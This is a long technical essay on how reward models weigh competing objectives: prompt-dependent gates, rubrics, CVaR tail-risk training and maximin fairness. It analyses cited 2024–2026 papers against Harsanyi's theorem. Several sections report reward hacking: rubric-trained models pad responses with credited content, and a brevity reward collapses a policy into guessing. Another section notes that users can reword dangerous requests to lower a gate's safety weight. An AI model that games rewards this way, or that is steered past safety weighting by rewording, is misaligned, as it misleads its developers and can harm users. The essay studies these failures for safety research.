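| Gate trained to concentrate its weights | 0.157 | 70.18% |

With five experts, an entropy of 0.996 corresponds to weights that typically differ from 0.2 by about 0.02, so the two gates that raised accuracy weighted the experts almost equally. Each expert is a linear function of the same features, so if the weights were exactly equal on every prompt, the mixture would be a single linear function. The gain of about two points must come from the small differences in weights or from the different training loss. Where the weights varied strongly with the prompt, accuracy was slightly lower than with no mixture.

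However, the concentrated gate adapted much better to new preferences. Wang, Mu and colleagues froze the experts and used 50 examples to readjust the gate for a particular preference, such as humour or scientific rigour. Average accuracy over seven preferences rose from about 46% to 72% with the concentrated gate, and from 44% to 53% with the ordinary one. The right weights can therefore matter a great deal, but this gain comes from learning what a particular person wants, which the prompt may not reveal.

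In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) estimated how much a system could gain from adapting to each prompt. They blended models each trained for one objective, and searched for the blend with the highest weighted total score on each prompt. This raised the total by up to 13.1% on a safety dataset and 24.7% on summarisation, compared with always blending the models in proportion to the user's weights. These are upper limits, because the search used each prompt's own scores, and the best fixed blend might have closed some of the gap. The weights on the objectives stayed fixed while the blend varied, so they were still maximising the same weighted sum, which doesn't conflict with Harsanyi's theorem.

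### Reading the weights

One attraction of a gate is that its weights help a developer see why a response scored well. They are only part of the explanation, as Wang, Mu and colleagues, who trained the concentrated gate, pointed out in a second paper, *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026). A weight shows which prompts an expert receives but not how the expert scores the responses. Suppose expert A has a weight of 0.9 and scores the first of two responses 0.1 higher than the second, while expert B has a weight of 0.1 and scores the first 2 lower. A contributes 0.09 in favour of the first response and B contributes 0.2 against it, so the second response scores higher overall despite A's larger weight.

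They instead rank examples by the expert's contribution, which is this product of weight and score gap. On one model, they selected the examples that best represented each expert and checked how often the expert and the whole model preferred the same response. The two agreed on 78% of the examples with the largest weights and 93% of those with the largest contributions. Part of that difference comes from the selection method, because an expert with a large contribution pulls the total towards its own choice. Under either selection, removing the expert reversed the model's choice in only about 8% of cases, so the choice seldom depended on one expert, even for the most representative examples.

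### Rubrics for a single prompt

A developer can write a new list of objectives, called a rubric, for each prompt instead of reweighting a standard list. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the usual reward as Σₖ wₖ · s(cₖ, x, y), where s is the score of response y to prompt x on criterion cₖ, and wₖ is that criterion's weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

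Criteria worth the same number of points can affect scores differently across prompts. In HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) says the scoring divides the points earned in each conversation by the maximum available, then averages over conversations. Suppose that advising the user to call an ambulance is worth 10 points in two conversations, one with 20 points available and the other with 100. Leaving out the advice lowers the score by 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The division also gives a conversation about dry skin as much influence as one about chest pain.

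Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) also point out, in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, that fixed points reflect how much a criterion should count but not how well it separates the responses the model currently produces. If every response already meets an essential criterion, its points raise all the scores equally and the model learns nothing from them. Yazdani and colleagues borrowed a method from exam design and trained a network to predict, from the prompt and the criterion's wording, how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates responses. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than a standard training method across four datasets. This result is evidence about how to set prompt-specific values, not about whether they are better than fixed ones.

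A rubric also can't penalise faults that its author didn't list. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that most of the points in the rubrics it examined reward a response for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and few penalise errors. Training greatly raised scores on the criteria that reward inclusion, while scores on those that penalise errors stayed flat or fell.

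### Gates that depend on the response

Some rules withhold credit because of what a response contains. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), one confirmed pitfall cancels credit for the final answer and every other criterion. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to maths and programming, where a model earns one reward for a correct answer and another for a desirable property such as brevity.

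Adding a reward for brevity to a reward for correctness can teach the model to guess instead of working through the problem. A short guess always earns the point for brevity, while a long attempt earns the point for correctness only if it succeeds. If long attempts succeed 90% of the time, the guess has the higher expected reward. Lowering the weight on brevity below 0.9 fixes this, but a problem that the model solves 5% of the time needs a weight below 0.05. A fixed weight low enough for the hardest problems gives the model little incentive to be brief on the easy ones. In experiments, Li and colleagues found that a lower weight delayed this collapse into guessing without preventing it, and that a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

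The gate gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct. With it, a 4-billion-parameter model found at least one correct answer in four tries at a rate of 0.581, compared with 0.220 for the plain sum, and its responses were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. This is a clear gain over a sum with fixed weights, but the gate uses the response's scores rather than the prompt.

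### Which premise fails

A prompt-dependent gate conflicts with one of Harsanyi's premises if we treat objectives as the individuals. Suppose two prompts are equally likely, and the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness are 0.9 and 0.1 for the first prompt and 0.1 and 0.9 for the second.

| Policy | Scores on prompt 1 | Scores on prompt 2 | Average of each objective | Average gated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
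| P | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Q | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 |

(These policies are not the P and Q of the thousand-prompt example.) Both objectives average 0.5 under either policy, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires indifference between P and Q. The gate strongly favours P, which no function of the two averages, including a fixed-weight sum, could do.

Expected utility still holds, because the developer maximises the average of Σᵢ wᵢ(x) rᵢ(x, y), which is a single number for each prompt and response. Choosing between P and Q at random gives 0.5, halfway between their totals, as the independence axiom requires. A gate therefore does not answer Diamond's objection, because if two responses to a prompt have equal totals, tossing a coin between them is no better than always giving the same one.

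The seriousness of the violation depends on what the scores mean. If we define new scores r̃ᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ(x) rᵢ(x, y), the gated total is their equally weighted sum, and the Pareto principle holds for their averages. If a harmlessness score of 1 represents the same amount of avoided harm on every prompt, the gate discards information about harm. If it only means "harmless, by the standards of this prompt", the gate supplies a scale that the score lacked.

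The conflict can also disappear if the individuals in Harsanyi's theorem are users. Someone may want accuracy from an answer about taxes and wit from a wedding toast. A gate whose weights match those preferences describes that person's utility function more accurately than fixed weights would, and adding up such functions over users satisfies all of Harsanyi's premises. The gate then conflicts with the theorem only if its weights differ from the users' own.

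### Harsanyi's theorem one prompt at a time

A defender of gates can reply that the Pareto principle relies on comparisons that the training data don't contain. Labellers compare responses to the same prompt, but never say whether a gain in helpfulness on one prompt makes up for a loss on another, so the data provide no evidence that only the average of each objective matters.

Suppose we apply Harsanyi's premises to a single prompt x, using only lotteries over responses to it. The theorem then gives

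Vₓ(p) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) Uᵢ(p) + b(x),

where p is a lottery over responses, Uᵢ(p) is objective i's expected score and b(x) is the prompt offset. A second prompt yields another sum with its own weights, and nothing ties the two sets together. Fixed weights follow only if the Pareto principle also covers policies that do better on one prompt and worse on another. Pitis's requirement that the same weights apply in every state is therefore a substantial assumption about how prompts compare.

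The reply supports varying weights, but preferences within a prompt determine only the ratios between its weights, not their overall size. Suppose one update to a model raises helpfulness by 0.2 on prompt 1, and another raises harmlessness by 0.1 on prompt 2. With the weights in the table, the weighted gains are 0.18 and 0.09, so the first update is better. If we multiply prompt 2's weights by ten, the second update's weighted gain becomes 0.9, and it is better instead.

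ArmoRM's gate avoids the gap by making the weights sum to one on every prompt, and HealthBench avoids it by dividing by the available points. Both are conventions about how much each prompt matters. They don't change which response scores highest on a prompt, but they affect how a network trades off one prompt against another and how far training moves the policy from its starting point on each.

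Evidence about importance would have to compare different prompts. A developer could ask people to choose between two assistants, one that gives a bad answer to 1% of medical questions and another that gives a bad answer to 20% of recipe requests. Someone who asks both kinds of question equally often and has no preference between the assistants treats a bad medical answer as 20 times as bad as a bad recipe answer. Measuring outcomes on a common scale, such as money lost, time saved or the probability of an injury, would also make prompts comparable. Absolute ratings help only if raters use the scale in the same way for every prompt. Raters who give 4 out of 5 to both a poem and advice on a fever may be equally satisfied with the two answers without considering them equally important.

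Even these choices show only how one person compares prompts. If the medical questions and recipe requests come from different people, the developer must also compare one person's gains and losses with another's, and no individual's choices can settle that comparison.

### When the gate is wrong

A gate that makes errors can do worse than imperfect fixed weights. Suppose a helpful but unsafe response scores 1 on helpfulness and −1 on safety, and a refusal scores 0 on both.

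| Weight on safety | Unsafe response | Refusal | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (gate recognises the danger) | −0.8 | 0 | Refusal |
| 0.1 (gate mistakes it for an ordinary request) | 0.8 | 0 | Unsafe response |
| 0.6 (fixed) | −0.2 | 0 | Refusal |

The mistake reverses the ranking. With a penalty strength of β = 0.2, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the unsafe response by exp(0.8/0.2), or about 55. A gate always gives the same prompt the same weights, so the mistake affects everyone who sends that prompt. Wang, Mu and colleagues observed such errors in their concentrated gate. For broad subjects, the expert that judged best often did not get the largest weight, which accounts for most of the lost accuracy.

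The way developers train gates makes rare errors hard to notice. ArmoRM's gate is meant to correct concentrated harm that averaging concealed in the policy, but its training also minimises an average loss over preference pairs. If dangerous prompts make up one pair in 1,000 and the gate gets all of them wrong, accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, a quarter of Dorka's improvement over ArmoRM.

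Average accuracy also counts all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose a prompt might be dangerous, and the gate averages the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 according to the probability of danger. The unsafe response then scores higher whenever that probability is below 50%. But if answering a dangerous request is 99 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, a ratio that pairwise labels don't contain, the model should refuse once the probability exceeds 1%.

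Users can also influence a gate, because they write its input. Someone who describes a dangerous request as an ordinary task may reduce the weight on safety, whereas fixed weights don't change with the wording. Rewording has a direct effect if the gate runs while the model is in use, as in the systems of Bohne and colleagues and of Kong and colleagues. If the gate is only part of the reward model, rewording affects responses through what the policy learned from that model. Kong and colleagues prove that their search improves results on prompts like those in training, but state that the proof doesn't cover adversarial prompts.

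Ignoring the prompt's wording isn't a good remedy, since context often changes the right answer. For example, a nurse who explains why she needs to know a lethal dose has given a relevant reason, but the gate can't check whether it's true.

### Gates written in words

Developers also publish guidelines that work partly as gates. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 suggests that when Claude can't check a user's reasons, it should imagine everyone who might plausibly send the message and ask which response would be best as a policy for all of them.

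Suppose a share m of the people who send a prompt would misuse the answer, each doing harm H, and each of the others would get a benefit B. Answering is better than refusing if (1 − m)B exceeds mH.

| Share who would misuse it | Harm per misuse | Benefit per other sender | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.1 | Answer |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 | 0.999 | 10 | Refuse |
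| 60% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.06 | Answer |

Everyone's gains and losses have the same weight here, yet caution matters much more in the second row than in the others. A fixed-weight sum over people can thus produce weights on helpfulness and harmlessness that depend on the prompt. It also ties those weights together, because it measures harms and benefits on one scale for every prompt. This method gives some protection against rewording, because if a phrase reliably gets an answer, people with bad intentions will start using it, and m will rise for messages that contain it.

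The estimates may be poor, particularly for rare and extreme harms, and a clever argument could shift them. For a few such cases, including help with weapons capable of mass casualties, the constitution sets firm rules that Claude shouldn't weigh against other considerations, however persuasive the argument for an exception. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how the company wants its models to behave, has a similar structure. In the October 2026 version, models should serve what people value, usually by following their instructions, but only within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

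A firm rule is stricter than the veto in *V-Rubrics*. A vetoed response loses its credit on one prompt, but high scores on other prompts can still make up for the loss in the average. A firm rule allows no such compensation, so no finite weight can represent it. Taken literally, the rule also violates the continuity condition of expected utility, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking it would outweigh any benefit. A model that reasoned this way could answer hardly any chemistry questions. Anthropic's constitution avoids this by reserving its firm rules for flagrant cases, where Claude knows that an action is forbidden or thinks it quite likely, and leaving the rest to judgement. The model still has to recognise a flagrant case from the prompt, so a written rule, like a learned gate, can fail when the prompt is misread.

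## Criteria that give extra weight to the worst cases

A developer can give more weight to the cases the model handles worst, rather than setting weights by the subject of the prompt. The most widely studied criterion of this kind is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which comes from finance. CVaR at level α is the average score over the worst fraction α of cases.

### Between the mean and the minimum

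At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary mean. As α shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train with an equivalent formula for a score Z,

CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[max(η − Z, 0)] }.

Here η is a threshold, and max(η − Z, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which a score falls below η. Raising η slightly raises the first term by the same amount but also increases the shortfall of every case below the threshold. The two effects balance when a fraction α of cases lies below η. Dividing the average shortfall over all cases by α then gives the average shortfall within the tail, and subtracting that from η gives the tail's average score. The formula is convenient for training because an algorithm can adjust η in small steps alongside the model, without sorting the scores.

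In the thousand-prompt example, policy P scores 0.80 on every prompt, while Q scores 0.85 on 990 prompts and −3 on the other 10. At α = 5%, the tail contains 50 prompts, so Q's tail average is (10 × −3 + 40 × 0.85)/50 = 0.08. With η = 0.85, the average shortfall is 0.01 × 3.85 = 0.0385, so the formula also gives 0.85 − 0.0385/0.05 = 0.08.

| α | Prompts in the tail | CVaR of P | CVaR of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
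| 1% | 10 | 0.80 | −3 |
| 5% | 50 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.80 | 0.465 |
| 100% (the mean) | 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.8115 |

For any α of at least 1%, Q's CVaR is 0.85 − 0.0385/α, which is higher than P's only if α is above 77%. Even a mild aversion to bad results therefore reverses the ranking by the mean. The drawback of a small α is that results outside the tail have no effect on the ranking. At α = 1%, a policy that scored −2.9 on every prompt would rank above Q.

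### Worst responses, worst prompts or worst users

The result also depends on the unit of evaluation. If we average each user's ten scores and then take the tail over users, it matters whether Q's bad prompts come from ten users (case 1) or one (case 2).

| α | Q, tail over prompts | Q, tail over users, case 1 | Q, tail over users, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −3 | 0.465 | −3 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.465 | 0.08 |
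| 10% | 0.465 | 0.465 | 0.465 |

With 100 users, the worst 1% is a single person. At α = 10%, the tail includes all ten affected users in case 1, so the two cases look the same. A developer who wants to detect harm that falls on one user therefore needs a small α as well as a tail over users.

A model can also give both good and bad responses to the same prompt. Suppose there are ten equally common prompts. Policy S always fails one of them, scoring 0, and always scores 1 on the rest. Policy T fails each prompt one time in ten. The table uses α = 10%.

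| Criterion | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Tail over all responses to all prompts | 0 | 0 |
| Tail over responses to each prompt, averaged over prompts | 0.9 | 0 |
| Tail over prompts' mean scores | 0 | 0.9 |

The third row penalises unreliability but barely penalises a prompt that the model always gets wrong. The fourth row does the opposite. The training methods below control tails over responses, either pooled across prompts or separately for each prompt. None of them tracks which user sent a prompt, so none controls the tail over users.

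### Training on the lowest-scoring responses

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to apply CVaR to language models. The model responds to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm updates it only on the responses with the lowest returns (the reward minus the drift penalty). Doing this from the start would leave the model few successes to learn from, so the algorithm uses the whole batch at first, then shrinks the selection at a constant rate until only a fraction α remains. The algorithm ranks all the responses in a batch together, so it controls the pooled tail, although Liu and colleagues describe the method's objective as a tail over responses to each prompt.

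Chaudhary and colleagues mainly used GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters. The tasks were to continue film reviews in a positive tone and to continue other texts without toxic language. They reported results on the hardest prompts, such as the opening of a scathing review.

| Task (higher scores are better) | GPT-2 | Standard RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.61 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
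| Wikipedia comments | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, a standard toxicity test | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

These are average scores on prompts chosen for their difficulty, so they don't directly measure the model's worst responses. The results for film reviews also varied considerably across three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.37 for standard RLHF and 0.51 for the risk-averse version.

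During training, the average return fell below that of standard RLHF, but part of this drop is automatic because the selected batches contain fewer high-return responses. In the tests, the risk-averse model scored higher than standard RLHF across all prompts, not only on the hardest ones. A method that maximises the mean should achieve the highest mean if it works perfectly, so this result is surprising. One explanation is that the risk-averse model moved further from its starting point. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts a fixed set of texts, rose from 44.3 to 47.4. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised both reward and perplexity. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training on the tail has no drawbacks.

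### One model for many levels of caution

Chaudhary and colleagues had to fix α before training, but another application might need a different value. Liu and colleagues instead train a single model that takes α as an input. In each round, they sample prompts and values of α, generate 32 responses to each prompt, and update both the model and a small network that predicts the threshold η for each prompt and α. Another small network uses α to blend five sets of adjustments to the model's parameters. Each prompt has its own threshold, so the method controls the tail over responses to that prompt.

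The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, trained with α set to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The tests used values of α in between, with 64 responses to each prompt. The scores below are the probability that a film review is positive and the negative of a harm score, so higher is better for both.

| Training | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% | Harm, worst 20% | Harm, worst 80% |
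|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Fixed α = 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Separate model for each test level | 0.68 | 0.91 | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One model with adjustable α | 0.67 | 0.90 | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model nearly matched the separately trained ones. A test with the much larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct led to the same conclusion. In the review task, training for the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% improved the tail by 0.37 and lowered the broader average by 0.10, although the standard deviations across five runs were about 0.25. In the harm task, the more cautious training did better on both measures. The main comparisons include no model trained on the plain mean, so they give only a rough idea of how much caution lowers average performance.

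Someone still has to choose α, and Liu and colleagues found no generally accepted procedure for doing so in other fields that use CVaR. They recommend that high-stakes services restrict users to a tested range of α, because an adjustable α lets users ask for less caution.

### Constraining the distribution of costs

A developer can also limit harm in the tail while maximising average reward. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD pools all responses to all prompts and compares the new policy's costs with those of a reference policy. The new policy has first-order stochastic dominance, in the sense of lower costs, if its cost is no higher than the reference policy's at every quantile, including the median and the 99th percentile.

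Dominance would guarantee an equal or lower value for every spectral risk measure. Each of these measures is a weighted average of the sorted costs, with weights that never decrease as costs get worse. The mean weights every quantile equally, while CVaR gives the worst fraction α of cases a weight of 1/α and the rest zero. The Gini function also gives more weight to worse outcomes, such as the three-quarters it gave to the worse-off of Ann and Bob.

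RAD's training constraint is much weaker than dominance. It requires

∫ w(q) · max(C_ref(q) − C_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where C(q) is the cost at quantile q, w(q) is its weight and κ is the required improvement. The integral adds up the improvements and ignores any quantile that gets worse. Suppose the reference policy has a cost of −2 on 90% of responses and 2 on the rest, while a new policy has costs of −14 and 20. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, so the new policy passes at κ = 10 even though its worst responses are far more harmful. Its mean cost falls by only 9, so it would fail an ordinary limit that required the mean to fall by 10. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% would reject it. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee requires the worsened quantiles to disappear, which they say typically happens as training converges.

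They tested several weightings on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, against Safe RLHF, which limits the mean cost.

| Method | Safe responses | Mean cost compared with Safe RLHF | Reward compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 55% | Higher | Lower |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | Similar | Similar |
| RAD, CVaR weights | 97% | Higher | Lower |
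| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | Similar | Similar |

With CVaR weights, the model gave more safe responses even though its mean cost was higher. This is the reverse of safety compensation, because a method that weights only the tail gains nothing from making safe responses even safer. Equal weights did not improve on Safe RLHF, as expected from such a weak constraint. Exponential weights, which rise smoothly towards the tail, gave most of the benefit without a clear loss of reward.

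The cost model that guided training also classified responses as safe or unsafe. When GPT-4o-mini compared responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests not used in training, the CVaR version won against Safe RLHF 28.6% of the time and lost 24.9%, a difference well within the variation across three runs. The exponential version did better, winning 28.0% of the time and losing 19.9%.

### Sampling bad outputs to make them rarer

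Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model produces it. As training succeeds, bad responses become rarer, so the model gets fewer chances to unlearn them. Selecting the worst of the model's own responses in a batch doesn't solve this, because even that one may be acceptable.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to look for bad responses. Their method, RePULSe, aims to sample response y to prompt x with a probability proportional to

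π(y | x) · exp(−t · r(x, y)),

where π is the policy being trained, r is the reward and t sets how strongly the search favours low rewards. Suppose the policy gives a response with reward −5 once in 10,000 tries and otherwise gives responses with reward 5. At t = 1, the exponential factor multiplies the odds of the bad response by exp(10), or about 22,000, so it makes up about 69% of the samples.

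Each training step combines an update that raises expected reward, using the policy's own responses, with one that lowers the probability of the bad responses that the second model has found. The second model keeps learning so that it continues to find bad responses that the policy is still likely to give. The method targets the low-reward tail of the responses to each prompt, but it penalises them without calculating CVaR.

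In a toy experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained a small model on one prompt with responses of at most two tokens, short enough to calculate the total probability of swear words almost exactly. This probability fell quickly and then levelled off under standard methods, but kept falling to a much lower level under RePULSe. Average reward was nearly the same across the methods.

Further experiments used models with 135 million and about 1 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 prompts. A response counted as bad if its reward fell below a fixed threshold. There was a trade-off between average return and the frequency of bad responses. RePULSe offered a better trade-off than standard methods for the larger model, and for the smaller one where bad responses were already rare. It used half as many policy updates as those methods to compensate for its extra sampling.

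These gains depended on training the policy almost to convergence. When drift penalties were weaker and further training still helped, standard methods that made the additional updates did considerably better. RePULSe also creates a model designed to produce harmful text, which someone could steal or misuse if the method were applied to a capable system.

### How unrelated prompts can reverse a choice

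CVaR violates the independence axiom. Suppose half of a service's prompts are medical questions and half are recipe requests, and the model always scores 1 on the recipe requests. On medical questions, the developer can choose a cautious policy that always scores 0.4 or a direct policy that scores 1 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise.

| CVaR at α = 10% | Cautious | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions only | 0.4 | 0 |
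| Medical questions and recipes | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Including recipe requests reverses the ranking of the two policies, even though both answer those requests equally well. When only medical questions count, the direct policy's failures make up the whole tail. When recipes are included, those failures are only 5% of all responses and make up half of the tail, and the other half is perfect answers.

In the same example, a planner who doesn't know what the next prompt will be prefers the direct policy. If a medical question then arrives and the planner recalculates CVaR for that question alone, the planner now prefers the cautious policy. Hammond accused Diamond of a similar inconsistency.

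A concave utility avoids the reversal. If we average f(u) = −exp(−10u), where u is the score of a response, the cautious policy gets −0.018 on medical questions and the direct one −0.100. Including recipes halves both values and adds the same tiny amount to each, so the cautious policy stays ahead. The formula for CVaR shows where the difference comes from. If η were fixed, CVaR would also be the average of a concave function. But the best η changes with the mix of prompts, from 0.4 for the cautious policy to 1 for the direct one with recipes. (The rectified penalty in RePO keeps its threshold at zero, so it doesn't have this problem.)

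A planner can stay consistent by keeping the original threshold. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) describes a plan for a series of actions that starts with the best η, subtracts each reward from it as the agent earns it, and chooses actions based on the current situation and the remaining threshold. In the medical example, keeping η = 1 gives an expected shortfall of 0.6 for the cautious policy and 0.1 for the direct one, so the planner stays with the direct policy. As with Epstein and Segal's rule for the coin toss, the planner must remember outcomes that could have happened but didn't in order to stay consistent.

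This remedy is less burdensome with a language model, because the developer usually fixes the policy before any prompts arrive. It doesn't answer the more basic objection that people with medical questions get riskier answers because other people's recipes turn out well.

When applied to pooled responses, CVaR violates the axiom that Diamond rejects, but it doesn't support the coin toss. For any fixed η, the formula is linear in the probabilities, so a random mixture of two policies can't have a higher CVaR than the better of the two. When applied to users' realised scores, CVaR can also violate the ex ante Pareto principle. In case 2, for example, all users may prefer Q in advance, but CVaR at α = 1% favours P.

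### Which prompt is the worst?

Finding the worst prompts requires comparing score levels between prompts, and pairwise comparisons don't provide those levels. Suppose two prompts are equally common and α is 50%, so CVaR equals the lower of the two scores. The last two columns add a prompt offset of 4 to prompt 1.

| Policy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | CVaR | Prompt 1 with offset | CVaR with offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
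| X | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The offset changes which prompt is worst for X and reverses the ranking of the policies, while the mean ranks them equally with or without it. In the thousand-prompt example, adding 4 to the scores on the ten bad prompts raises Q's CVaR at α = 1% from −3 to 0.85, but P's stays at 0.80.

Averaging over prompts requires only that improvements be comparable across prompts, while a criterion based on the worst prompts also requires comparable starting levels. Sen similarly points out that Diamond's example relies on comparing levels of welfare, while Harsanyi's sum requires comparing only gains and losses.

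The objection doesn't apply to tails over responses to a single prompt. Adding a constant to all scores for that prompt raises every policy's CVaR by the same constant, so it doesn't change how the objective of Liu and colleagues ranks policies. The offset doesn't affect RePULSe either, because it cancels in the sampling probabilities. Both methods still need comparable units across prompts if one network has to trade off performance between prompts. Because both ignore the absolute level of scores, neither can identify a prompt on which every response is equally bad.

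Ni and Lai remove the constant by measuring every outcome against one fixed reference, which works because all their episodes start from the same situation. A developer with many prompts could give each prompt its own reference response and subtract that response's score. If P supplies the references, Q scores −3.80 on the ten bad prompts and 0.05 on the rest, regardless of the offsets. But the tail then consists of the prompts on which the model has lost the most relative to P. A user whom both policies fail completely would score zero and get no extra weight.

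Absolute labels are another solution. Sentiment and toxicity classifiers, like those Chaudhary and colleagues used as reward models, score all texts on a common scale. A general chatbot would need ratings that are just as comparable across subjects.

### Few samples and magnified errors

A tail average uses only a small part of the data. Liu and colleagues used 64 responses per prompt in testing, so the worst 20% contains 13 responses and the worst 1% would contain one. If scores vary as much within the tail as overall, estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes roughly 1/α times as many samples, or 100 times as many at α = 1%.

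Suppose Q fails on exactly 1% of prompts in the long run, and a test draws 1,000 prompts at random. The test could easily include 7 failures instead of the expected 10. The estimated mean would then be only slightly too high, at 0.823 instead of 0.8115, but the estimated CVaR at α = 1% would be about −1.85 instead of −3.

CVaR also magnifies errors in the scores, because it gives each case in the tail up to 1/α times its weight in the mean. If a reward model wrongly gives P a score of −10 on one prompt in 1,000, P's mean falls by 0.0108, but its CVaR at α = 1% falls by 1.08, from 0.80 to −0.28. P still ranks above Q, but an error of that size could easily reverse the ranking of two policies whose CVaRs are closer.

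Ni and Lai study how such errors accumulate when some of the feedback is dishonest. Their algorithm learns from K comparisons, of which an adversary has reversed up to C. They measure its regret, the total gap in CVaR between the policies it used and the best one, and prove that the main terms of this regret grow no faster than

(d/m) · √(K/α) + (d/m) · C/α,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features that determine the reward, and m is the lowest rate at which the probability of preferring an outcome rises with its reward. The first term comes from ordinary uncertainty and the second from reversed labels. Moving from the mean to α = 1% multiplies the first term by 10 and the second by 100. If we divide by K, the second term depends on the share of reversed labels divided by α, so the guarantee says little unless that share is well below α. This is an upper limit on the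 damage, and actual losses may be much smaller.

The algorithm reduces the damage from false labels by giving less weight to comparisons where the current reward estimate is most uncertain, because a false label could do the most harm there. It sets each weight before receiving the label, so the label can't influence the weight. In simulations of four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently lowered regret compared with the same method without weights. The theory covers simple decision problems with linear rewards, which are far more tractable than training a language model.

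Searching for bad outputs, as RePULSe does, helps with the shortage of samples but not with errors in the reward model. If the reward model gives a harmless response a very low score, the second model will learn to produce that response and training will suppress it. Zhao and colleagues encountered a mild version of this problem in their evaluation, where nonsensical or irrelevant text also tended to get low rewards. Their strict threshold for counting a response as bad excluded most of that text but also missed some undesirable responses.

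## Protecting the worst-off users, and random choice between responses

To protect the worst-off users directly, a developer needs a reliable score for each user, which few services have. Researchers have instead sorted users into groups, averaged the scores within each group and tried to raise the lowest average. Maximising the lowest value is called maximin and is the extreme form of CVaR. As in Diamond's coin toss example, the best policy by this measure may choose its answer at random.

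### One prompt, two groups, three responses

Suppose two equally large groups send the same prompt, and the model can't tell which group a user belongs to. Response a is perfect for group 1 and useless to group 2, and response b is the reverse. Response c is a weak compromise.

| Policy | Group 1's expected score | Group 2's expected score | Mean of the two | Lower of the two | Expected lowest score |
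|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between a and b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always c | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An equally weighted sum ranks the first three policies equally and c last. Maximin over expected scores, an ex ante criterion, picks the coin toss. Maximin applied to each response, an ex post criterion, picks c, because one group gets nothing whichever way the coin lands.

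Each form of maximin gives up one of Harsanyi's premises. The ex ante form ranks a and b equally but prefers a mixture of them to either, which violates the independence axiom. The ex post form satisfies that axiom but violates the ex ante Pareto principle, since both groups expect more from the coin toss than from c.

Under an ex post criterion, as with RePO's penalty, a mixture of responses can't be better than the best response in it, so a developer never needs a random policy. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) makes this point about a model that knows only some of its user's preferences.

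The disagreement also depends on c being a poor compromise. If c gave each group 0.6, all three criteria would pick it. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026), which studies decisions about people in general, similarly finds that random policies improve the trade-off between performance and fairness only where deterministic policies leave a gap in it. When fairness means raising the worst-off group, randomising adds little unless the decision-maker's gains are very uneven and conflict with those of the people affected.

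### Training for the worst-served group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, applied the ex ante form to language models. Their method doesn't need group labels.

1. Start with several reward models, and assign each user to the one that best predicts that user's comparisons.
2. Refit each reward model to its own users' comparisons, then reassign the users. Repeat until the groups settle.
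3. At each step of policy training, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the policy to raise it.

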